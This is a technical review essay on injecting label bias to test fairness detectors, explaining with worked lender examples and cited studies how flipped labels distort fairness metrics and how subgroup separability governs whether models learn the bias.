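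It's not obvious whether random or informed flips are more realistic. A biased loan officer probably finds it easier to turn away a borderline applicant than an excellent one, and informed flips imitate this. Careless record-keeping for one group's repayments might look more like random flips. It seems best to test with both where possible.

Another potential weakness of informed flips is that they rely on a model's ranking. Massaging, one of the remedies that Legast and colleagues tested, also uses a model to rank people, then changes labels near the decision boundary until the groups have equal rates. This is close to informed flipping in reverse. A detector or remedy built on a similar ranking might do better on informed flips than on real bias, because the tester chose the flips in the same way.

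*Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) uses a more targeted method still. It estimates which training labels most affect the prediction for one person and flips those first, so that individuals can find out whether biased labels could have changed their outcome. Using this method to inject bias would severely test a detector that compares groups, because a few well-chosen flips might change a decision while barely changing either group's base rate.

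Finally, a researcher can have people introduce the bias. *ProbLog4Fairness* uses a dataset of 856 students whose real exam results are known. Lenders and Calders primed annotators to be biased against boys, then asked them to predict who had passed. The real results serve as clean labels and the annotators' predictions as corrupted ones. Because the flip rate isn't set in advance, the researcher has to estimate it by comparing the two sets of labels. According to a calculation in *ProbLog4Fairness*, estimating it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 184 people in the affected group whose true label is positive.

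### Corrupting one subgroup

Bias may affect only some members of B, such as young women rather than women in general. Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, injected such bias to test a detector that searches through subgroups. They took people's attributes from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, but generated the outcomes themselves. In each of 100 datasets, they chose a protected group at random, then a random subgroup within it.

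They worked with log-odds. If someone's chance of a positive outcome is q, the log-odds are log(q / (1 − q)), which are zero at 50% and grow without limit as q approaches 100%. One of their injections had two steps:

1. Subtract a fixed amount μ from the true log-odds of everyone in the subgroup.
2. Redraw their outcomes using the new chances.

People with the same attributes outside the protected group kept their original outcomes. In terms of probability, the shift changes q to

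q × exp(−μ) / (1 − q + q × exp(−μ))

Using log-odds keeps the result between 0 and 1, but a given μ doesn't correspond to any single flip rate. With μ = 1, a 90% chance falls to 77%, a 50% chance to 27% and a 10% chance to 4%, which is equivalent to flip rates of 15%, 46% and 61%. This puts the method somewhere between random and informed flips, because everyone's chance falls but the weakest candidates lose the largest share of theirs.

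The effect also shrinks when measured across the whole group. Suppose everyone has a 50% chance of a favorable label and the subgroup is a quarter of B. A flip rate of 46% in the subgroup is then only about 12% across B, which leaves a disparate impact ratio of 0.88. A detector that applied the four-fifths rule to the whole group would miss it.

Redrawing labels complicates the count of flips. If the original chance of a positive label is 50%, independent redraws turn 73% of the subgroup's positives negative, but they also turn 27% of its negatives positive. The base rate still falls by 46%, from 50% to 27%. To make labels flip only from positive to negative, a tester can draw one random number per person and use it for both sets of labels.

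Boxer and colleagues treat the redrawn COMPAS outcomes, which record reoffending, as true. The predictions, which they left unchanged, then overstate the subgroup's risk. A label-flipping test would instead treat the redrawn labels as false. The same arithmetic works for both, but the tester needs to be clear about which set of labels counts as true.

As a control, Boxer and colleagues also shifted the true and predicted log-odds together. This gives the subgroup a real difference in base rate while keeping the predictions accurate, so whether a detector should flag the subgroup depends on the definition of fairness it uses.

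### Training labels, test labels, or both

The tester trains a model on one part of the data and examines its predictions for the people in the other part, the test set. The tester must decide whether to corrupt the labels in the training data only or in the test set as well. In practice, this often depends on whether they inject the bias before or after splitting the data.

Hinnefeld and colleagues and De Vos and colleagues injected bias before splitting the data into training and test sets, so their test labels were corrupted too. *GFLC* and *ProbLog4Fairness* use clean test labels, as Ceccon and colleagues did when they measured harm. Legast and colleagues used the same split at every level of bias, which let them score each model on both the clean and corrupted versions of its test set.

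Scoring decisions against clean test labels shows how much harm the injected bias did, while scoring them against corrupted labels shows what an auditor would see. In the lender example with informed flips and a 50% cut-off, the same decisions have a gap in true positive rates of −0.28 against the clean labels but only −0.11 against the corrupted ones. A test of a detector should therefore corrupt both the training and test sets, unless the detector's users would have a clean test set, and keep a clean copy of the test labels for grading.

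De Vos and colleagues measured fairness by comparing the two groups' scores. This comparison doesn't require labels, so corrupted test labels didn't affect it. The corrupted labels did affect the measure of predictive performance, which is higher when a model reproduces the injected bias.

Many developers also hold back a validation set to choose between versions of a model. Ceccon and colleagues corrupted this set as well as the training set. That is sensible, because clean validation labels could help a developer choose a version that resists the bias, and a real developer wouldn't have those clean labels.

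A tester who wants to examine predictions should check that the flipped labels have affected the model. For the handwritten digits, Jørgensen and colleagues tried several model designs, picked the one that the flips affected most clearly, and confirmed that its accuracy had clearly dropped. This choice guarantees that there is an effect to find, but it probably makes detection easier than it would be with a model less sensitive to bad labels.

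## Which fairness metrics can see flipped labels?

Whether a metric responds to flipped labels depends mostly on whether it uses labels as ground truth. Wrong labels in the test set can't change a metric that uses only predictions. A metric that compares predictions with those labels can miss the bias completely, or report bias in a fair model.

Suppose 400 of the invented lender's 1,000 past borrowers in each group repaid. The tester flips a quarter of group B's "repaid" labels, so the labeled repayment rate stays at 40% for A but falls to 30% for B. Calculated from the labels alone, the statistical parity difference is −0.10 and the disparate impact ratio is 0.75, so a detector that applies the four-fifths rule flags bias.

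It gets more complicated when the detector examines a model's predictions. Take a *copying model*, which reproduces the corrupted labels perfectly, and a *fair model*, which ignores the flips. In both groups, the fair model approves 80% of the people who really repaid and 10% of those who really defaulted. In group B, the approvals look like this:

| Group B | People | Copying model approves | Fair model approves |
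|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid, label still "repaid" | 300 | 300 | 240 |
| Repaid, label now "defaulted" | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Really defaulted | 600 | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 380 |

In group A, the copying model approves only the 400 people who repaid. The fair model approves 320 of them, plus 60 of the 600 who defaulted.

### A perfect score for a biased model

An auditor who has only the corrupted labels sees 300 people in group B marked "repaid". The copying model approves all of them and nobody marked "defaulted". Its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% in both groups, so the equalized odds difference is zero.

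But 400 people in group B repaid, and the model approves only 300 of them. Measured against the clean labels, B's true positive rate is 75% and A's is 100%, so the equalized odds difference is 0.25. Legast and colleagues call a metric *bias preserving* if a model that perfectly reproduces the target labels always satisfies it. Equalized odds is bias preserving when the auditor uses corrupted labels, but not when they use clean ones.

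### A bad score for a fair model

The fair model has the opposite problem. Of the 700 people in B now marked "defaulted", it approves 60 who actually defaulted and 80 who repaid. Its apparent false positive rate for B is therefore 140/700, or 20%, compared with 10% for A. An auditor would see defaulters from B apparently approved twice as often as defaulters from A, and conclude that the model favours B, the group the labels are biased against. If the lender then tightened its standard for B, the model would become unfair to B.

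The table compares the metrics on both models and both sets of labels.

| Metric | Copying model, clean labels | Copying model, corrupted labels | Fair model, clean labels | Fair model, corrupted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal opportunity difference | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False positive rate, B minus A | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.10 |
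| Equalized odds difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

With corrupted labels, equalized odds gives the wrong result for both models, and so does precision, the share of approved people who have a positive label. The copying model's precision is 100% in both groups whichever labels the auditor uses, because everyone it approves did repay. The fair model's precision is 84% in A but, against the corrupted labels, appears to be only 63% in B.

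### The general formula

Both errors depend on how the model treats the people whose labels the tester flipped. As before, f is the flip rate and p is group B's true base rate. For group B, let

- k = the share the model approves among people who kept their positive labels
- a = the share it approves among people whose labels the tester flipped
- u = the share it approves among people whose labels were negative all along

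A share 1 − f of B's deserving people kept their labels and a share f lost them, so

true positive rate, clean labels = (1 − f)k + fa

true positive rate, corrupted labels = k

The flipped labels join the real negatives. As a share of all B's negative labels, they are

w = fp / (1 − p + fp)

which gives

false positive rate, clean labels = u

false positive rate, corrupted labels = (1 − w)u + wa

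The copying model has k = 1 and a = u = 0. Its true positive rate on the clean labels is 1 − f, so the real gap is −f whatever the base rate, but there is no gap on the corrupted labels. A fair model with a true positive rate of t has k = a = t. Its true positive rate is the same on both sets of labels, but its false positive rate appears to rise by w(t − u) on the corrupted labels. In the example, w is 100/700 and t − u is 0.7, so the rise is 0.10.

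Error-rate metrics can miss the bias even if the model doesn't reproduce the corrupted labels perfectly. Suppose it approves 80% of the people in B who still have positive labels and 10% of everyone else in B, including the 100 whose labels the tester flipped. Its error rates in B exactly match those of the fair model in A when measured against the corrupted labels, but its true positive rate in B is only 62.5% when measured against the clean labels.

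The apparent gap in false positive rates for a fair model grows as the model gets more accurate, because t − u grows. A perfectly accurate model would have an apparent false positive rate of 14% in B and 0% in A. The gap also grows as positive labels become more common. With the fair model's error rates and a quarter of B's positives flipped, it is 0.02 at a base rate of 10% and 0.35 at a base rate of 80%.

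### Random flips spare the true positive rate

If the tester flips labels at random, nothing in people's features distinguishes those who lost their positive labels from those who kept them. A model will therefore approve both at the same rate, apart from chance, when it is tested on people it wasn't trained on, so a = k. The copying model can exist only on its own training data, where it may have memorised individual labels. Because a = k on new people, the equal opportunity difference is the same against clean and corrupted test labels. Ceccon and colleagues found that random flips strongly affected group B's true positive rate. They used unaltered test labels, but an auditor with randomly flipped test labels should have found much the same gap.

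Patterned flips are more dangerous. In the earlier lender example with informed flips, the model refused all ten people whose labels the tester had changed, so a = 0. This is why the true positive rate gap was −0.28 when measured against the clean labels but only −0.11 against the corrupted ones.

Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, prove a related result about models required to satisfy a fairness metric on corrupted training data. If the corruption flips the same share of B's positive labels to negative at every feature value, then a model that satisfies statistical parity or equal true positive rates on the corrupted data also satisfies it on clean data. A model with equal false positive rates on the corrupted data generally doesn't have them on clean data. As in the lender example, this happens because the flips leave a representative sample of B's positives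 but mix deserving people into B's negatives.

The pattern reverses if the bias favours A instead. Suppose the tester leaves B's labels alone and changes 100 of A's 600 "defaulted" labels to "repaid". The fair model approves 10 of those 100 people, so A's true positive rate appears to be 330/500, or 66%, against 80% for B. Both false positive rates stay at 10%. Equal opportunity now gives the false alarm, and the model again appears to favour B.

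Liao and Naghizadeh tested their results on FICO credit scores, treating the recorded repayment rates as true, then lowering them for Black borrowers. Models with a parity or true positive rate constraint still satisfied it on the original data. With a false positive rate constraint, the gap in false positive rates grew from under 0.01 to about 0.04. Results on the *Adult* census data and a German credit dataset mostly agreed. In the German data, though, giving undeserved positive labels to older applicants barely affected the true positive rate gap, partly because there were few such people to relabel.

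In real data, nobody knows how the model treats people with wrong labels. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, calculate what an auditor can still conclude. Their main example is the COMPAS tool, which predicts reoffending, although auditors can only check its predictions against rearrests. If police are less likely to catch white reoffenders, some white defendants have the wrong label. (A "positive" here is a rearrest, so a false positive is someone whom the tool rates high-risk but the police don't rearrest.)

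The observed false positive rate for white defendants was 23%. Suppose another 12% of all white defendants reoffended without being caught, which would make their reoffending rate equal to that of Black defendants. Fogliato and colleagues' formula then gives a true false positive rate between about 4% and 29%, depending on how many of the uncaught reoffenders the tool had rated high-risk. In most of the possible cases, the gaps between Black and white defendants were larger than those observed. Under some assumptions about the errors, a gap could change sign.

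### An early test of six metrics

Hinnefeld and colleagues' 2018 experiments were an early direct test of which metrics respond to label bias. Three of their six metrics use only predictions:

- **Difference in means** is the statistical parity difference.
- **Disparate impact** is the ratio defined earlier.
- **Normalized mutual information** measures how much a person's prediction reveals about their race, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

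The other three compare predictions with labels:

- **Equal opportunity** is the gap in true positive rates.
- **Equal mis-opportunity** is the gap in false positive rates.
- **Difference in residuals** takes the average of prediction minus label in each group, and subtracts one group's average from the other's.

In the lender example with corrupted labels, the difference in residuals is 0 for the copying model and +0.10 for the fair one, so the copying model wrongly appears fairer, as it does under equalized odds. Normalized mutual information is about 0.008 for the copying model, which looks negligible even though the same predictions fail the four-fifths rule. This metric also has no sign, so it can't show which group the model harms.

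The researchers created label bias by giving white and Black citizens different cut-offs for a positive label. To add sampling bias, they kept 80% of white citizens with scores of at least 0.5, 20% of the other white citizens, and every Black citizen. Without sampling bias, everybody had a 50% chance of inclusion. On each of the four datasets (neither bias, label bias only, sampling bias only, and both), they trained a logistic classifier, a simple model that estimates a probability from a weighted combination of a person's features.

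In Experiment A, which assigned race at random, the dataset with neither label bias nor sampling bias correctly scored as least biased on all six metrics, and the dataset with both scored as most biased on all except the difference in residuals. Most of the metrics responded about equally to the two biases, but the difference in residuals responded more to label bias, and equal mis-opportunity responded more to sampling bias.

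Equal opportunity probably responded, even though it used corrupted labels, because real models reproduce labels imperfectly. A classifier that approves people with at least a 50% chance of a positive label tends to miss more of the positives in a group where positives are rare. The different cut-offs made positive labels much rarer among citizens marked Black, so the true positive rates could differ even when measured against the corrupted labels. Equal opportunity misses the bias completely, as in the lender example, only when the model reproduces both groups' labels equally well.

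In Experiment B, which kept people's real races and base rates of 12% and 54%, every metric already showed substantial bias before any was injected. Adding label bias barely changed most metrics, so a user would have seen little sign of it. Sampling bias had a larger effect.

One possible reason is that the readings had little room to get worse. The ratio of the two base rates was already 0.22, and a classifier trained on such data may approve very few Black citizens even without label bias. Hinnefeld and colleagues concluded that no metric works everywhere. For groups with unequal base rates, they recommended normalized mutual information for finding sampling bias, called disparate impact particularly unsuitable, and said label bias was extremely challenging to find. I trust their general warning more than their ranking of metrics, because the ranking comes from one confidential dataset,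 one type of model and one strength of label bias.

### Equalized odds under unequal noise

Hinnefeld and colleagues' cut-offs moved labels in one direction within each group. Akpinar and colleagues used their sandbox, a simulator for injecting bias, to study label errors in both directions that were more common in one group than the other. They tested whether requiring a model to satisfy equalized odds would help it recover from these errors. Their experiment treated equalized odds as a remedy, but it also exposes a problem with using it as a detector.

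They simulated 60,000 people, 20% of them in a minority group, and used half for training. Each group had its own rule for assigning positive labels, and about half of each group qualified. They then flipped 40% of the majority's training labels at random and between 0% and 45% of the minority's. They trained a logistic model under an equalized odds constraint and measured how often it agreed with the best possible classifier, which follows the original rules exactly. They repeated this 50 times.

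Agreement in the minority group got worse as the two noise rates moved apart, because even the best classifier fails equalized odds on the noisy labels. If 40% of the majority's labels are wrong, a classifier that follows the original rules will have an apparent true positive rate of 60% and an apparent false positive rate of 40% for that group. If only 20% of the minority's labels are wrong, its apparent rates for the minority will be 80% and 20%. The equalized odds difference is 0.20, even though the classifier follows the correct rules for everyone. Forcing the difference to zero pushes the model away from those rules.

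Parity metrics miss flipped labels when the base rate is 50%, because flips in the two directions cancel out and half of each group still has a positive label. The best classifier also approves half of each group. Statistical parity difference is therefore zero on both the labels and the predictions, even though one group's labels are less accurate. Equalized odds detects the difference in label quality, but an auditor could easily mistake that difference for a flaw in the model.

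Equalized odds can also fail when the noise is equal but the base rates aren't. Write η for the share of labels that are wrong in both groups. The best classifier's apparent true positive rate is then

(1 − η)p / ((1 − η)p + η(1 − p))

At η = 0.4, this is 60% for a group with a base rate of 50% and 86% for one with a base rate of 80%. Akpinar and colleagues simulated these base rates and also removed 40% of the minority's positive examples from the training data. The constrained model's predictions matched the best classifier's for only 42% of the minority, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

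These results come from one simulated setting with a high noise rate of 40%. But the formula shows that the problem isn't specific to this simulation, and less noise would produce a smaller version of the same problem.

### Scoring the same models on clean and corrupted labels

Legast and colleagues checked how much this matters across many models. They used four datasets, three training algorithms and bias strengths from 0 to 0.9, and tested models with eight different remedies and with none. They scored each model on clean and biased versions of the same test set, using five metrics. Three were accuracy, statistical parity difference and equalized odds difference. The other two look at individuals. *Balanced conditioned consistency* measures whether similar people get similar predictions, and the *generalized entropy index* measures how unevenly the model's mistakes help and harm people.

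Label bias in the test set distorted accuracy, equalized odds and the entropy index. It had no effect on statistical parity or consistency, because neither uses the test labels. The distortion was often large enough to change which models looked good. On the Open University science course, the two remedies that did best on the clean labels looked poor on the corrupted ones. Both were versions of *reject option classification*, which changes uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the other. Three other remedies looked good on the corrupted labels but were much less accurate on the clean ones: relabelling the training data to equalise the groups, hiding group membership from the model, and adjusting the model's decisions to satisfy equalized odds.

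In the lender example, a model that was right about everyone would have an accuracy of 90% in group B and an equalized odds difference of 0.14 when measured against the corrupted labels. The model that copies those labels would have an accuracy of 100% and a difference of zero.

*ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark for comparing fairness methods, found a similar reversal with human bias. It used Lenders and Calders' school data, with real exam results as the unbiased labels and the primed annotators' predictions as the biased ones. Methods that balanced accuracy and fairness better on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. On the unbiased labels, fairer models were also more accurate, so there was no trade-off.

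As the bias grows, the distortion can change from overstating the gap to understating it. Parikh and colleagues shrank the outlines in women's face images and measured how much better a model's outlines matched the labels for men than for women. With half of the women's outlines corrupted, the apparent gap was 11.4 percentage points and the real one was 5.5. With three quarters corrupted, the apparent gap fell to 10.0 while the real one rose to 17.0, so an auditor would have thought the model was getting fairer. This fits the lender example if the model mostly drew correct outlines when half were corrupted, and was marked down for them, but began to copy the shrunken ones when three quarters were.

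Automatic labels can cause similar errors without anyone injecting bias. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) compared a tumour-outlining model's results with outlines by radiologists and by software. The gap between age groups was 40% larger when measured against the software's outlines.

The choice of labels also affects how noisy the scores are, which is a further problem for detectors that rely on statistical significance. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) scored a model's predictions for neck scans against expert labels and found no significant differences between groups in 63 comparisons. When they scored the same predictions against labels from another model, 11 of the 63 were significant. The two models had trained on some of the same expert labels and so agreed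 closely, which reduced random variation in the scores. An age gap of 0.6 points on a 100-point scale then became statistically significant, though every age group scored above 97.

### Why not use only parity metrics?

Wrong test labels don't affect parity metrics, but legitimate differences between groups do, so parity metrics shouldn't be used alone. Suppose that 40% of A and 30% of B really repaid, and that all the labels are correct. A model that is right about everyone has a statistical parity difference of −0.10 and a disparate impact ratio of 0.75. The copying model has the same values, and any other metric computed from the same records would also be identical in the two situations.

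More generally, if a model has a true positive rate of t and a false positive rate of u in both groups, then

statistical parity difference = (t − u) × (B's base rate − A's base rate)

When base rates differ, a more accurate model has a larger parity gap, even if its error rates are identical in both groups. Hinnefeld and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, which is far more common in women. A model that predicted it equally often in men and women would satisfy parity but be useless.

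Parity metrics also depend on who is in the test set. Legast and colleagues found that selection bias, meaning an unrepresentative sample, distorted all five of their metrics. Statistical parity made models look fairer than they were when low-scoring members of the disadvantaged group were more likely to be missing, and less fair than they were when the missing people were successful members of the disadvantaged group and unsuccessful members of the other group.

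To see the second effect in the lender example, we can return to equal base rates and correct labels, and remove half of B's 400 repayers from the test set at random. The fair model approves 160 of the remaining repayers and 60 of the defaulters, which is 27.5% of B's 800 people, against 38% of A. The statistical parity difference is −0.105, slightly worse than the copying model's. The equalized odds difference, which was misleading with flipped labels, correctly stays at zero. Favier and colleagues prove that if selection works against only one group, even a model that recovers the fair world exactly will usually have a non-zero parity difference on the biased sample.

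Label-flipping tests tend to make parity metrics look better than they are, because testers usually start with equal base rates and a representative sample. Under those conditions, any real parity gap in the predictions comes from the injected bias or the model, and no legitimate difference between groups can cause a false alarm. An auditor who relies on parity in the field needs reason to think the same conditions hold there.

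Where that isn't plausible, it may be better to correct a small sample of labels than to keep looking for a metric that works without correct labels. In the original lender example, 100 of B's 700 "defaulted" labels are wrong. Checking a random 30 of those 700 against bank records would find at least one error 99% of the time, and a similar check in A would find none. Estimating the gap in true positive rates would take a larger sample. Some labels can't be checked at all. For example, no record shows whether a rejected job applicant would have been good at the job.

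## Do flipped training labels always make the model unfair?

No, a model can train on data in which 20% of group B's positive labels are wrong and still treat both groups alike. If a detector that examines the model's predictions finds no bias, the detector may be too insensitive, or the model may not have learned the bias. A tester who knows only the flip rate can't tell which, and will probably record a miss either way.

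Whether flipped labels make the model unfair depends largely on *subgroup separability*, which is how well the model's inputs predict someone's group. Researchers usually measure it by training another model to predict the group and calculating that model's AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the second model gives a random member of B a higher "probably B" score than a random member of A. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. If group is itself an input, separation is perfect by definition.

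### Separate rules and blended rules

Take all the people whose inputs look the same to the model, such as applicants with the same income and job. A model that fits its labels well will learn what share of them have a positive label, which is a weighted average:

learned chance = (share of them in A) × (A's chance) + (share of them in B) × (B's chance)

*The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) uses this formula to explain when label bias makes a model unfair. If the inputs reveal the group, nearly everyone who looks like a given member of B is also in B. The average then consists almost entirely of B's corrupted labels, so the model learns a separate, harsher rule for B. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) similarly concludes that when groups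 are separable, the best model that isn't given the group as an input behaves much like the best model that is.

If the inputs contain no information about group membership, the weights are the same for everybody. Jones and Glocker (2025) point out in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that these weights equal the groups' shares of the whole dataset. The model then learns one blended rule and applies it to both groups.

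The blend is easy to calculate. Suppose that people with certain features have a chance q of a positive label in either group, that B makes up a share s of the data, and that the tester flips a share f of B's positive labels at random. Then

learned chance = (1 − s)q + s × q(1 − f) = q(1 − sf)

With f = 0.2, this is what the model learns about the invented lender's borderline applicants, 70% of whom repay:

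| What the model learns | Chance for A | Chance for B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 70% | 56% |
| Blended rule, B is 50% of the data | 63% | 63% |
| Blended rule, B is 10% of the data | 68.6% | 68.6% |

When B is half of the data, blending halves the harm to B but harms A equally. When B is a tenth of the data, the harm nearly disappears. Both blended models treat the groups the same, so a metric that compares predictions between the groups should show no bias.

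### When the decisions change

A lower predicted chance affects a decision only if it crosses the cut-off. For a cut-off c, random flips turn an approval into a refusal once

f > (1 − c/q) / s

where s is 1 if the model has learned a separate rule for B. With a cut-off of 50%, B's borderline applicants lose their approvals at a flip rate of about 0.29 under separate rules. Under a blended rule with equal groups, it takes 0.57. If B is a tenth of the data, the formula gives 2.9, which is impossible. Even flipping every positive label in B would leave the learned chance at 63%.

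The next table shows the share of applicants the lender approves. As before, 40% of each group are strong applicants (85% repay), 20% are borderline and 40% are weak (5% repay).

| Flip rate | Separate rules (A / B) | Blended, B is 50% (A / B) | Blended, B is 10% (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% / 60% | 60% / 60% | 60% / 60% |
| 0.3 | 60% / 40% | 60% / 60% | 60% / 60% |
| 0.6 | 60% / 0% | 40% / 40% | 60% / 60% |

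At f = 0.2, the decisions contain no bias in any column. A detector that compared predicted probabilities could still find bias under separate rules, because the average probability is 50% for group A and 40% for group B. At f = 0.6, the evenly blended model refuses a third of the people it used to approve, but every gap between the groups is still zero.

These figures assume random flips. As the earlier lender example showed, informed flips can push borderline applicants across the cut-off sooner. The effect also depends on how the lender makes decisions. If it approves a fixed number of top-ranked applicants, a blended rule would not change its decisions, because the blend multiplies everyone's chance by the same number and leaves their order unchanged.

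Real data usually fall between the two extremes. Suppose 80% of the applicants with some set of features are in B. Then s is 0.8 for all of them, including the 20% in A. At f = 0.4, a borderline applicant's learned chance falls to 48%. The model therefore also refuses members of A who resemble B, which narrows the gap between the groups without helping anyone.

### Tests on medical images

Jones and colleagues tested this theory on five collections of skin photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays. They made eleven comparisons between groups of people defined by sex, age, race or skin tone. Separability ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal images to 0.99 for sex in one set of X-rays. A positive label means disease, and the harm is a missed diagnosis. For each comparison, they changed a random 25% of one group's positive labels to negative. They trained ten models on the corrupted labels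 and ten on the originals, then tested them all on unaltered labels.

Accuracy didn't fall significantly in any of the five comparisons with separability below 0.9. Above that level, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group usually lost little. In one set of X-rays, though, mislabelling women's images also reduced accuracy for men. The researchers think the model had learned separate rules, which left it with fewer useful examples for men.

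The corrupted labels also changed what the models encoded. To measure this, the researchers froze each trained model and retrained only its last layer to predict group. Models trained on corrupted data encoded more group information where the images contained more of it, while models trained on the original data showed no significant association. Parikh and colleagues likewise found that biased outlines made groups easier to separate in a model's internal features. Encoding more group information could be a useful but indirect sign that a model has learned the bias, since a model can encode group without treating anyone differently.

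The 2025 primer repeats the accuracy results unchanged. It adds that removing group information from a model's internal features improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group when separability was high, but substantially reduced it for both groups when separability was low. That fits the theory, because a model that can't distinguish the groups has no group-specific rule to remove.

These comparisons don't establish 0.9 as a safe limit, because all six above it use chest X-rays and all five below it use other images. Disease is also far more common in the X-ray collections, so flipping 25% of women's positive labels corrupts 23% of all women's labels in CheXpert, an X-ray collection, but only 3% in HAM10000, a skin collection. Accuracy therefore had much less room to fall in HAM10000, whatever its separability. The retinal collection has only 420 images, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

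Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, avoid most of these problems by varying how separable the groups are within one dataset. They trained models to classify about 192,000 mammograms as showing dense or non-dense breast tissue. In each run, the groups were either the three scanner manufacturers, which a model could identify perfectly, or three random groups of equal size, which a model couldn't distinguish at all. In one group, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the less extreme of the two "dense" categories as non-dense.

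They then set a single cut-off that gave an overall false positive rate of 10% on a validation set. They did this once with clean validation labels and once with corrupted ones. The table shows the true positive rate for the group with flipped labels, always measured against clean test labels.

| Group with flipped labels | Share of images | Separability | No flips | Flips, clean cut-off | Flips, corrupted cut-off |
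|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random group | 33% | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Fujifilm | 3% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| GE | 8% | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Hologic | 89% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Flipping labels in one random group did not create a gap between the groups. With the corrupted cut-off, the true positive rate fell by about nine points in all three random groups, as the blended rule predicts. Flipping labels for Fujifilm or GE mainly lowered the rate for that manufacturer's images, while the rates for the other manufacturers stayed between 0.90 and 0.94.

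The Hologic result depends almost entirely on the cut-off. Stanley and colleagues suggest that the flips lowered the model's scores for dense Hologic images, but that a cut-off based on clean labels moved down with them. With corrupted labels, many correct positive predictions counted as false positives, so keeping the false positive rate at 10% required a much higher cut-off. A tester who corrupts the training labels but chooses the cut-off with clean ones could therefore remove most of the bias they meant to inject. (Scanner manufacturers aren't protected groups, and demographic groups are rarely this easy to separate.)

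### How the gap grows with the flip rate

Ceccon and colleagues covered a wider range of data. In their flipping experiments, they used clean test labels and left the protected attribute out of the models' inputs. The table adds two datasets and a flip rate of 1 to the earlier results, which come from logistic regression on the tabular data and neural networks on the images. The last two columns show how flipping every positive label in B changed each group's true positive rate.

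| Dataset and attribute | Separability | Gap at f = 0 | Gap at f = 0.2 | Gap at f = 1 | A's rate | B's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.52 | 0.44 → 0.03 |
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.53 → 0.05 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin images), skin tone | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.61 → 0.42 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.82 → 0.54 |
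| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.85 → 0.22 | 0.68 → 0.07 |
| Folktables, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.83 → 0.75 | 0.79 → 0.66 |

A model trained on Adult comes close to learning separate rules for women and men. Flipping every high-income woman's label almost eliminated correct positive predictions for women but barely affected men. In Folktables, the same treatment moved the gap by only four points, about as much as it varied between repeated runs. Ceccon and colleagues also removed the inputs most correlated with group, one at a time. As separability fell, the gap grew more slowly with the flip rate, especially in Adult. This is better evidence that separability matters than comparing datasets, which differ in many other ways.

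The COMPAS results show that the gap can be misleading. Both groups' true positive rates collapsed, but the gap between them ended slightly smaller than it began. Another type of model, a support vector classifier, stopped giving anyone a positive prediction at f = 1. Its gap therefore fell from 0.18 to zero, which counts as perfectly fair under equal opportunity, even though this was the most heavily corrupted model.

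Separability is nearly the same in COMPAS and Folktables, so it can't explain why the damage was so much greater in COMPAS. Group size probably explains some of it. B makes up 40% of COMPAS but 11% of Folktables, according to Ceccon and colleagues' figures. Under a fully blended rule at f = 1, a person's 80% chance of a positive label would fall to 48% in COMPAS, just below a 50% cut-off, but only to 71% in Folktables.

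The results for German credit and the skin images are another reason to doubt the 0.9 limit, since both gaps grew considerably despite lower separability. Jones and colleagues used the same skin collection but found no significant loss of accuracy at a flip rate of 0.25. The two teams defined the groups and the disease labels differently, but the choice of metric probably matters too. Only about 10% of the darker-skinned group in Jones and colleagues' version had positive labels, so the eight-point fall in true positive rate that Ceccon and colleagues found at f = 0.2 would lower that group's accuracy by less than one point.

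### Biased examples in a prompt

People often put a few labelled examples in a language model's prompt instead of training it on labelled data. Biased examples can affect the output, but the size of the effect varies a lot.

Separability seems to matter here as well. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and two other models from 2024 example medical images in which disease was more common in one group. They selected correctly labelled images rather than flipping labels, but the resulting difference in base rates is similar. On skin photographs, where the models could identify skin tone accurately, average predictions for the two groups moved up to about 30 percentage points apart. On chest X-rays, where the models were much worse at identifying sex, the largest difference was about 10 points. This evidence is suggestive at best because it comes from only two datasets.

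When a language model generates tables of synthetic people, group membership is fully visible because it's written in a column. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of high earners among women in the example records while keeping it at 50% among men. The share of high earners among the generated women followed the examples, more closely with 80 examples than with 20, while the share among the generated men stayed near 50%.

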